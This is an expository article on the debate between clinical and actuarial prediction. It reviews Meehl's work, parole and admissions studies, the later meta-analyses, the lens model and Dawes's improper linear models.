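# Clinical versus actuarial prediction, and how much knowledge of the particular case is worth

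## What was the dispute between clinicians and statisticians about?

Psychologists have long debated whether forecasts of what a person will do should be made by an expert who weighs the evidence (clinical prediction) or by a fixed rule (actuarial prediction). Such forecasts include whether a prisoner will break parole and how well a student will do in the first year of college. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the book as reporting that 16 to 20 studies had compared experts with rules, and that in all but one the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Later reviews, covering more than a hundred studies, found much the same.

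### The Illinois parole study

The earliest comparison of clinical and statistical prediction known to Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, 1,000 from each. (Grove and Meehl correct Meehl's 1954 book, which gives the total as 1,000.) Burgess looked at 21 factors for each man, including type of offence, sentence length, age and previous offences. According to Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, a man got one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group with a below-average rate of parole violation. Burgess then added up the points, giving every factor equal weight.

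Schuessler reprints the resulting table, which covers 1,000 men, presumably one prison's share:

| Points out of 21 | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Turning such a table into yes-or-no forecasts requires a cut-off. Suppose the rule predicts that men with seven points or more will keep their parole and that the rest will break it. Of the 890 men with seven points or more, 681 kept their parole, and of the other 110, 76 broke it. The rule is therefore right about 757 of the 1,000 men, so its hit rate, the share of forecasts that turn out correct, is 75.7 per cent. This is only slightly better than the 71.5 per cent hit rate from predicting success for everybody, since 715 of the men kept their parole.

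Meehl's book gives figures for two prison psychiatrists who had made their own forecasts. When they predicted success they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the rule. When they predicted failure they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent. So the psychiatrists were somewhat better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. But the comparison depends on the rule's cut-off. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports the figures for a stricter cut-off of ten points: 86 per cent right on success and 51 per cent on failure. With that cut-off the rule does at least as well as either psychiatrist on both. The psychiatrists also had an advantage over the rule, because they could put a man down as "doubtful" and make no forecast, and nobody knows how many men they left out in this way.

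### Three kinds of prediction

Clinical prediction means combining the evidence informally, in one's head or in discussion with colleagues. A parole board does this when it discusses a case, and so does a psychiatrist who reads a file and forms an impression. The method is called "clinical" because Meehl had psychologists and doctors in mind, but the term also applies to a dean who reads applications.

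Mechanical prediction means following a fixed procedure, such as an equation, a table or a computer program, that always gives the same output for the same data. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule that bases its predictions on recorded frequencies of past outcomes, as Burgess's table does. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht gives the example of the income threshold that decides who qualifies for a tax credit. It is an algorithm, but nobody derived it by counting what happened to earlier taxpayers. Grove and Meehl make the same point about computer programs that print out an interpretation of a personality test.

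These definitions concern how a forecaster combines data and place no limit on what the data are. Meehl insisted on this distinction because critics kept mistaking the dispute for a contest between test scores and interviews. A psychologist can interpret test scores impressionistically, and a clerk can enter an interviewer's impressions into a formula. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items required considerable interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff correctly identified 52 and 49 per cent. Much of what went into the scale was psychiatric judgment, so the staff's lower accuracy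 can't have been simply a failure to notice the right things.

A smaller study in Meehl's book separates the two steps more cleanly. Skilled readers of case records rated fairly complex factors from first interviews, and a crude index built from their ratings predicted clients' later progress reasonably well. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions were worthless, and they did not agree with one another.

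A common response was that sensible people use both methods, so there is nothing to argue about. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a dental school applicant. If the equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the person. It has to choose one forecast, so it would be useful to know which kind is more often right. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, lists the argument that the problem was real as one of Meehl's four main contributions.

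### Sarbin's counsellors

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin ran a test that gave the experts far more information than the statistical rule used. The task was to predict the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. A clerk made the statistical forecast by putting each student's high-school rank and college aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students.

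Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, made the clinical forecasts. They had both of the clerk's numbers, a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form on which the student described details such as siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. The counsellor then interviewed the student.

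Sarbin measured accuracy by what psychologists call validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. It runs from 1, when the two line up perfectly, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1. If four students with predicted grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 actually get 2, 1, 4 and 3, the forecaster has correctly separated the two weaker students from the two stronger ones but has the order within each pair wrong, and the correlation is 0.6. Validity is unaffected by a constant error, so the correlation would still be 0.6 if every prediction were a whole grade higher. This matters in practice because counsellors in a later study of 543 freshmen tended to predict grades that were too high.

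The counsellors' predictions had a validity of 0.69 for women and 0.35 for men, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl wrote in 1954 that there was no significant difference between the methods, whereas Grove and Meehl describe the difference for men as significant. With only 73 men, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the earlier reading looks safer. Even on that reading, the counsellors were not measurably more accurate than a clerk putting two numbers into the equation, although they also had the extra tests, the long form and the interview.

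### What makes a comparison fair

Grove and Meehl counted a study only if it met certain conditions, including that both methods forecast the same outcome for the same people. Otherwise, one method might have had easier cases. A "doubtful" category causes the same problem, because an expert who may skip the hard cases will look better than a rule that has to answer every time. Where they could, Grove and Meehl treated "maybe" as a forecast halfway between yes and no.

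Grove and Meehl also included only studies in which both methods used the same information, or one used part of what the other had. The rule never had more data than the expert, and in most of the studies the expert had more. When an expert with more data wins, the extra data may be the reason, so the result shows little about which way of combining evidence is better. But extra data can't explain why an expert only ties or loses.

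The outcome should also be measured independently of the forecasts, and Wittman's study falls short of this. The staff met to judge how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspect that their earlier forecasts influenced those judgments. This would have made the psychiatrists' forecasts look more accurate than they were, yet they still did worse than the actuarial predictions.

Another issue was cross-validation, which means testing a rule on cases not used to build it. Any rule fitted to a set of cases will pick up some of their chance features along with the real pattern. The index built from the case readers' ratings correlated 0.62 with progress in the original sample and 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. Sometimes the drop is much larger. Schuessler describes a table that a researcher named Sanders built from 5,683 federal prisoners, in which violation rates changed steadily from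 one score to the next. Among 2,838 men released in the following months, the pattern was erratic.

Sarbin's equation passes this test, but Burgess's table, as Schuessler describes it, fails because the outcomes of the same men determined which factors earned a point. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters because the sample was large and the table used no fitted weights. They also say that the favourable factors came from expert opinion, which does not match Schuessler's account. They are probably right that the effect is small, but a large sample alone doesn't guarantee this, since Sanders had an even larger one.

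Meehl also acknowledged weaknesses in the statistical side's evidence. Some of the early studies included almost no information about how skilled their clinicians were, and only five reported results for each clinician separately. Perhaps a few experts do beat the rule. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, one of three members of the dean's office predicted the grades of 100 freshmen better than the equation did, though not significantly. Researchers would have to track such people over time to tell whether their success was due to skill or luck.

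Hit rates and correlations both handle probabilities badly. A forecaster who gives a man a 51 per cent chance of keeping parole and one who gives him 99 per cent have made the same yes-or-no prediction. The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

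Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in case i and yᵢ is the outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three men chances of success of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and only the first succeeds. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16, and their average is 0.27. Saying 0.5 each time would have scored 0.25, which is better, because the confident mistake about the second man outweighed the other two forecasts.

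Burgess's table also performs better when judged by the Brier score. Giving every man the overall success rate of 71.5 per cent yields a score of about 0.20, and giving each man the rate for his row yields about 0.16. That is a reduction of more than a fifth, whereas the hit rate rose by only four points. Most of the table's value lies in distinguishing a 2 per cent risk from a 34 per cent risk, and a hit rate does not reflect that difference when both men fall on the same side of the cut-off.

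### Allport's objection

All these measures average over many people, and some psychologists thought this was the wrong way to think about a person. Gordon Allport, a leading theorist of personality, wrote in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes, that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." He argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not therefore have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He will either offend again or go straight, depending on the pattern of his own life, and someone who knew all the causes in his case could predict perfectly which he would do, accidents aside.

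The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill met the same argument in medicine, where critics of statistics said that every patient is unique. Hill replied in 1952 that if this rules out using statistics, it also rules out relying on clinical experience, because a doctor who prefers one treatment does so based on what happened to earlier patients, perhaps two or three, perhaps twenty.

Meehl's reply, as he and Grove give it, starts with a patient who asks the physician recommending an operation how often it works and how many people die of it. The physician answers that the patient is a unique individual and should not want to be a mere statistic. Nobody would accept that answer. In a harsher example, a mad dictator makes a prisoner choose between two six-chambered revolvers, one with five bullets and the other with one, for a single round of Russian roulette. There is no group and no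 long run, and the prisoner will end up either alive or dead. He should still take the gun with one bullet, because it gives him a five-in-six chance of surviving instead of one in six.

The revolver example addresses the strongest part of Allport's argument. Once the cylinder has stopped turning, the bullet's position determines what will happen, just as Allport supposed that the causes in a delinquent's life determine what he will do. The prisoner can't see the bullet, so the odds are still his best guide. Allport was right that full knowledge of the causes would predict better than any frequency, but no parole board has that knowledge. The only way to find out whether a board's partial knowledge improves on the frequency is to check the board's forecasts.

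### The reference-class problem

Grove and Meehl concede a real difficulty close to Allport's. A frequency always belongs to some group, and each person belongs to a great many groups. Their example is Meehl's own chance of dying within the next year. He was a white man aged 75, and insurers have plenty of data on such men. He also had a heart valve damaged by rheumatic fever, which raises the figure. He was not overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, all of which lower it. Some thickening of the heart's left ventricle raises it again. Each of these figures is a correct frequency for the group it describes, and they all differ. The group a forecaster uses is called the reference class, and Meehl's death has as many probabilities as there are reference classes that include him.

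The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1938 using the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory as it stands, because stability comes in degrees and no particular size makes a class large enough. Classes also shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and Burgess's 21 factors, scored as yes or no, would make more than two million groups for 3,000 men. Burgess avoided this by adding up the points and using only the total, ignoring which facts produced it, so most rows of his table held a useful number of men. Even so, the bottom row has only 25, and its violation rate of 76 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

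Experts who judge informally face the same problem. A counsellor who thinks that students like this one usually struggle has also picked a comparison group, without saying which one or how many students were in it. But the counsellor can take account of a fact so rare that nobody has kept figures on it. For example, a professor who is statistically likely to go to the cinema tonight will stay home if he has a broken leg.

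## How often do simple rules match or beat experts who know the case?

An expert can allow for facts that a table of frequencies leaves out, such as a broken leg. If such facts were common and experts used them well, experts should have the better record. In 1957, three years after his book, Meehl recounted the studies and found 27 that compared the two methods. The rule was clearly better in 17, the methods were about equal in 10, and the clinicians were better in none. (Grove and Meehl later said that clinicians were better in none of the studies from before 1954 either, although the book had allowed one exception.) Meehl conceded that nobody had designed these studies to show clinicians at their best, and he invited anyone who thought a better study would favour the clinician to carry one out.

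### Wins, ties and losses

Counts of wins depend on how the reviewer defines a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and converted their results to a common scale, so that hit rates and correlations could be compared. It counted a study as a tie unless one method led by at least 0.1 on this scale. Rules did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 were ties.

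For hit rates, the scale uses the arcsine of the square root of the proportion correct. This stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain. If clinicians are correct for 60 per cent of patients, they score 0.886 on the scale, and a rule that is correct for 70 per cent scores 0.991. The gap of 0.105 is just large enough to count as a win for the rule. Across the usual range of hit rates, the threshold is about 9 to 10 percentage points. Some later summaries put it at 5 points, which would be correct for another common version of the scale that doubles every value.

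The threshold is therefore demanding, and some of the ties hide differences that would matter to a hospital. If a rule is right 68 per cent of the time and the clinicians 60 per cent, the result counts as a tie, as does the reverse. Among Sarbin's freshmen, the result was a tie for the women and a narrow win for the equation for the men.

This research is usually summarized as showing that rules "match or beat" experts, and many of the results are matches. The rule clearly won in slightly less than half of the 136 studies and the clinicians in 1 in 17, while neither side clearly won in the rest. The average margin was also modest, with mechanical predictions about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the details of the analysis, Grove and colleagues put the rule's share of clear wins at 33 to 47 per cent and the clinicians' share at 6 to 16 per cent. Even with the lowest figure for the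 rule and the highest for the clinicians, the rule won twice as often. When the two tie, the rule still has a practical advantage, because applying a formula costs far less than holding a case conference.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. They reviewed 67 studies, which yielded 92 effect sizes (standardised measures of the difference between the methods). Among the 48 effect sizes that met their strictest conditions, statistical prediction was 13 per cent more accurate than clinical prediction. A Palo Alto University summary of research on violence risk also cites a figure of 17 per cent from the same review for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour. But *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) lists only four studies behind the review's comparison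 for offending, with an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked both sides to be more temperate.

### Hiring and admissions

A counsellor who meets a freshman once may not know much about that student or about what the first term will demand. Assessors who choose managers for a company they know well should have a better chance. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, reviewed 17 studies of hiring, promotion, training and university admission, with 25 samples between them. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question, and in many cases they had more information about the applicants than the rule did. These are the average validities:

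| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Rule with ideal weights | Rule applied to new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Both columns for the rule correct for overfitting, which cross-validation is meant to expose. The "ideal weights" column estimates how well the rule would do if its weights came from the whole population. The last column estimates how well it would do if an employer worked out the weights from one group of people and applied them to the next. If the employer kept refining the weights as results came in, the rule's performance would fall between the two estimates.

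Kuncel and colleagues report that the rule improves the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent, from 0.28 to 0.44. With the stricter figure of 0.40, the improvement is still 43 per cent. For advancement and the other academic outcomes, the rule's lead disappears on the stricter figure. The result for training is based on only 188 people.

Neither the rule, with its validity of 0.44, nor the experts predicted most of the differences in employees' performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, which is about 19 per cent for the rule and 8 per cent for the experts. The rule's advantage can still matter to an employer. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a company hiring three in ten applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system, measured in acceptable hires, if it let experts combine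 the information by judgment.

Before any correction, the rule had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. That count is biased toward the rule, because researchers had fitted many of the formulas to the same people whose results they then predicted. One formula combined interviews, ability tests, work exercises and several other measures for just 35 employees, and it reached a correlation of 0.82 with their rated potential. A formula with that many inputs would fit 35 people fairly well by chance. In eight of the comparisons, however, the rule added or averaged the scores with equal weights, which avoids the bias from fitting. The rule had the higher correlation in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17.

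Experts beat the rule in only one sample, which consisted of 38 graduate students. The faculty's ratings had a validity of 0.74, against 0.54 for the rule. The faculty also had a measure of the students' earlier achievement that the rule left out, and this extra information may explain their advantage.

### Whether knowing more helped

In some of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the clinicians had exactly the same data as the rule, and in others they had more. If case-specific knowledge improved the clinicians' forecasts, the rule's lead should have been smaller in the studies where they had more data. It was practically the same in both groups, at 0.10 in one and 0.11 in the other.

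The rule's average lead over clinicians was 0.224 when they had access to interview material and 0.070 when they did not. If the clinicians were right 60 per cent of the time, the rule would be right about 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. The two averages come from different studies, and those with interviews may have differed in other ways, for example by involving patients who were harder to judge. But the difference is consistent with Meehl's book, in which the case readers' direct forecasts from first interviews failed. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) suggests that when a person weighs everything informally, impressions from an unstructured interview dilute better information, such as grades and test scores.

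The psychologist Paul Slovic tested the effect of extra information more directly, by giving the same experts different amounts of it. Eight horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 races, with progressively more data about the horses. Their average accuracy did not change. Three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed the same, while all eight grew steadily more confident. Eight people are too few to rule out a small benefit from the extra data, but the rise in confidence may help explain why experts value detailed knowledge of a case so highly.

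One kind of extra information that does seem to help clinicians is the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is among people in general or in the relevant group. Viljoen and colleagues report that Ægisdóttir's review found a smaller gap between clinical and actuarial methods when clinicians also knew the base rate. A base rate is knowledge about a class of cases, the sort of thing an actuarial rule already contains.

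The eight studies that clinicians won are weak evidence that knowing more about a case helps. Clinicians had more data than the rule in seven of them, and Grove and Meehl attribute the wins to a combination of chance and this extra information. But clinicians also had more data in most of the 136 studies, including many that they tied or lost. If they had this advantage in about 60 per cent of all the studies, then at least seven of eight studies picked at random would show it about one time in ten. The eight wins are compatible with additional facts occasionally being decisive, but the averages suggest that in other studies the additional facts did nothing or did harm.

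Clinicians' experience made no significant difference to the results that Grove and colleagues collected. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) had more evidence on experience itself. It pooled 75 studies and found that clinicians with more education or practice were slightly more accurate, by about 0.12 standard deviations. So experience probably helps a little, but a benefit that small would be hard to detect in a comparison with rules, and it is much smaller than most people expect from a long career.

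Therapists had a better opportunity in a recent trial than in most of the older studies, because they were predicting the progress of their own patients. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) covers roughly 130 people in treatment for self-injury. The therapists, who spent an average of four hours on each patient, predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. So did a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. The program was right 67 per cent of the time and the therapists 63 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did better than predicting success for everyone, which would have been right 49 per cent of the time.

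The researchers then added the therapists' predictions to the program's data. The combination was right 65 per cent of the time, no better than the program alone, which suggests that the therapists knew nothing important that the program lacked. Therapists who felt more confident were no more accurate, and the therapists did not improve as they treated more patients. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a small contribution from the therapists, though probably not a large one.

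### Holt's objections

Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University and Meehl's most persistent critic, argued from 1958 onwards that the studies were too poor to settle the matter. The statisticians usually had records of earlier outcomes and could work out what predicted them. The clinicians often had to forecast outcomes they had never had a chance to study, such as college grades. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction, and wanted a test of "sophisticated" clinicians who had done the same preparatory work as the statisticians. He also objected to crude measures of success and to rules that nobody had tested on new cases.

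Grove answered that the rule's advantage held up across different tasks, kinds of judges, levels of experience and types of data. Holt would therefore need a flaw that biased very different studies in the rule's favor. Some of the known flaws, such as the experts' extra data and their freedom to call a case "doubtful", favor the experts.

This is a good argument about which method is better on the whole. It is less convincing about the size of the gap, because several of the faults that Holt named favour the rule. Viljoen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, from research on violence and other offending. They examined nine earlier reviews and 46 of the studies of unaided judgment that those reviews relied on. The 46 studies covered 11,174 people, and nearly two-thirds of them dated from the 1980s or earlier. They judged that 41 of the 46 had a high risk of bias.

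Many of these studies had not recorded a forecast. Only 15 used a clinician's explicit rating of risk. In another 19, researchers inferred the forecast from a legal decision, such as whether to release a prisoner. But an official may release someone because the jail is full, or hold someone because the crime was serious, without predicting future violence. Also, 25 of the 46 studies did not include a rule, so reviewers had to compare their results with those of rules tested on other people. In a 2009 review of sexual offending, for example, the figure for unaided judgment came from 11 studies and the figure for actuarial tools from 81. Differences between the groups of offenders could explain part of any gap between the two figures.

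Statistical models looked much more accurate without cross-validation. In a 1994 review, Douglas Mossman measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.50. Clinicians averaged 0.67. Statistical models averaged 0.89 on the cases used to build them but 0.71 on new cases, which reduced their lead over clinicians from 0.22 to 0.04. The smaller lead was still statistically significant.

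Clinicians in ordinary practice face a further disadvantage, because they may act on their forecasts. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient is dangerous may arrange closer supervision or more treatment. If this prevents an attack, the forecast will count as a false alarm. In 38 of the 46 studies, the clinicians made their judgments as part of their work, whereas researchers scored the structured assessments only for research.

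Two experiments bear on Holt's complaint that clinicians had no chance to learn. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online who had no special training, and asked them to read descriptions of real defendants and predict which would offend again. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool used in American courts. But they were told after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, which seldom happens to practising clinicians. In 2020 another team, led by Zhiyuan Lin, found that risk tools were significantly more accurate than people who received no such feedback. Some of the rules' advantage over experts may therefore come from the lack of feedback in experts' usual work.

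The researchers behind the 2021 review called for studies that test both methods on the same people, and much of the same team later gathered such studies in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance, included only direct comparisons, and found 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending in general significantly better than unaided judgment. The advantage remained when the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending. Holt was right that weak designs had exaggerated some results, but studies with better designs have not reversed them, at least for offending.

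Practitioners' responses have varied widely across fields. By 2009, 88 per cent of American pretrial agencies used risk assessment tools. A 1987 survey cited by Kuncel and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of psychologists who assess individual job candidates combined the evidence purely mechanically, although close to half used some mixture of methods. *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (2026) reports a survey in which about one in ten clinicians used a statistical method to reach their final assessment, while 80 per cent weighed the evidence by experience and judgment.

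## Why do simple rules do so well?

An expert's forecasts can go wrong because the expert gives some facts too much weight and others too little, treats similar cases differently from one day to the next, or is trying to predict something that the known facts hardly determine. Researchers separate these causes with the lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik.

### The lens model

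Suppose a counsellor predicts the grades of 100 students from their school ranks and test scores. Brunswik's followers call such facts cues. A researcher can fit one linear equation that predicts the students' actual grades from the cues, and another that predicts the counsellor's forecasts from the same cues. (A linear equation multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results.) The lens model equation then splits the counsellor's accuracy into parts:

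rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, achievement, is the validity of the judge's forecasts.
- Rₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the equation that best fits them. It is therefore also the validity of the best linear rule for those cases.
- Rₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the equation fitted to those forecasts. It is 1 if the judge always applies the same weights.
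- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is 1 if the judge's usual weights are as good as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual weights in the cases where the outcome also departs from the best linear rule, and in the same direction. C therefore measures insight beyond the linear rule, such as noticing an unusual pattern or a fact that is not among the cues.

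If C is zero, a judge with G = 0.9 and Rₛ = 0.7 has a validity of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38, on a task where Rₑ = 0.6. An equation fitted to the judge's own forecasts applies the same weights every time, so its validity is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The best linear rule reaches 0.60. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 0.16 of the 0.22 gap between the judge and the best rule, and imperfect weights account for the other 0.06.

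The judge would need a lot of insight to close this gap. C would have to be about 0.28 for the judge to do as well as the equation fitted to the judge's own forecasts, and about 0.39 to do as well as the best rule.

A judge may have a low Rₛ because of carelessness or because they depart from the usual weights for good reasons. C shows whether those departures made the judgments more accurate. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) omit the C term from the equation because it is usually small enough to ignore.

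The main evidence on its size comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which collects lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 combinations of task and setting and almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 combinations.) G averaged 0.81, Rₑ 0.79 and Rₛ 0.80. C averaged only 0.05, with a median of zero. The judges' validity averaged 0.55, compared with 0.64 for equations fitted to their forecasts.

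The figure for C is less conclusive than it looks. Karelaia and Hogarth entered C as zero for the many papers that did not report it. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments with novices, often with only two or three cues, which left little room for insight. In the 27 settings with experts, C averaged 0.17. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other faults in the studies, which may have biased their estimates.

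Experts do seem to have some insight, but it added little to their accuracy. At the experts' average values, the C term adds about 0.06 to their validity and inconsistency takes away about 0.09. The two nearly cancel, and equations fitted to the experts' forecasts had a validity only 0.01 higher than the experts themselves. The best linear rules did far better, with an average validity of 0.74 against the experts' 0.49. The 0.74 is somewhat inflated, because researchers tested those rules on the same cases they had fitted them to. But G was only 0.68 for the experts, so poor weighting probably reduced their validity more than inconsistency did.

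Extra facts often fail to help, perhaps because people find it harder to give each fact its proper weight when there are more of them. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues, but only 0.71 with more than three.

Practice improved judgment, which supports Holt's complaint that clinicians in the early studies had no chance to learn. In experiments that gave people repeated trials, the validity of their judgments rose by an average of 0.18 between the first block of trials and the last. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people learned more when told the outcome of each case. People did learn more when told how the cues relate to the outcome, which is roughly the information in an actuarial table.

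### Goldberg's clinicians

If inconsistency makes experts less accurate, an equation that imitates an expert should predict better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Using only 11 scores per patient from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, each psychologist rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

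Goldberg then fitted a separate linear equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, so anything useful in the equation's weights came from the psychologist. Yet 25 of the 29 equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. In three of the other four cases the difference rounded to zero, and in the last it was 0.01. Among 200 patients from one of the seven settings, each of the 29 equations did better than its psychologist.

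Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions lead the same person to rate the same scores differently at different times. This random variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. The equation keeps the psychologist's average weights and drops the variation. It also drops any valid insight that a linear equation can't express, so it predicts better than the psychologist only if removing the variation improves accuracy more than losing the insight reduces it.

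The improvement was small. The psychologists' average validity was 0.28 and their equations' was 0.31. In one of the seven settings, the psychologists did better than their equations, by 0.20 to 0.13. When Goldberg built the equations from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

Averaging also removes random variation, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical equation. An equation fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports Goldberg's explanation, since an equation should add little once averaging has removed most of the noise. It also suggests that the psychologists shared a little insight that the equation did not capture. C was 0.13 for the averaged ratings, compared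 with 0.08 for the typical psychologist.

None of these methods did as well as a rule based on the diagnoses. A simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others had a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Goldberg intended the imitation method for situations with no usable record of outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre, where staff seldom learn what happened to callers.

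### Equal and random weights

Goldberg's result seems to show that experts have good principles but apply them inconsistently. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes questioned whether the principles are good. If an equation succeeds because it captures an expert's principles, it should do better than one with random weights.

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, made the comparison on data from five earlier studies. They put all the cues on a common scale and arranged them so that a higher value always pointed to a higher outcome. They then drew a random positive weight for each cue, and repeated this 10,000 times for each study. Dawes calls such equations "improper" linear models, meaning that nobody chose the weights to fit the outcomes. The average validities were as follows:

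| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
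| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. So an equation fitted to a judge gets most of its accuracy from the judge's knowledge of whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction, and from applying the same weights to everyone. The judge's views about which cues matter most added little. The table's figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee that predicted future faculty ratings is less reliable than some of the others, because it comes from only 23 students.

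Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people in much the same order. Suppose one admissions officer counts grades twice as heavily as test scores, and another does the opposite. If grades and test scores are unrelated, the two officers' totals still correlate at 0.80. If the two measures correlate at 0.5, as measures of ability often do, the totals correlate at 0.93.

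Adding cues also cancels some of the error in each. Suppose three cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. Their plain sum correlates 0.9/√4.2, or 0.44, with the outcome. Equal weights likewise always do better than the average set of random weights, because averaging many random sets gives equal weights and cancels the errors peculiar to each set.

Equal weights can even beat weights fitted to the outcomes, as they did in three rows of the table, because a regression on a small sample overfits. Dawes estimates that equal weights tend to predict new cases better when there are fewer than about 15 or 20 cases per cue. Goldberg's data included 861 patients and 11 scores, about 78 patients per score, and the regression predicted better than equal weights, by 0.46 to 0.34. Grove and Meehl found that across their 136 studies, rules with fitted weights did best and unweighted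 sums somewhat worse.

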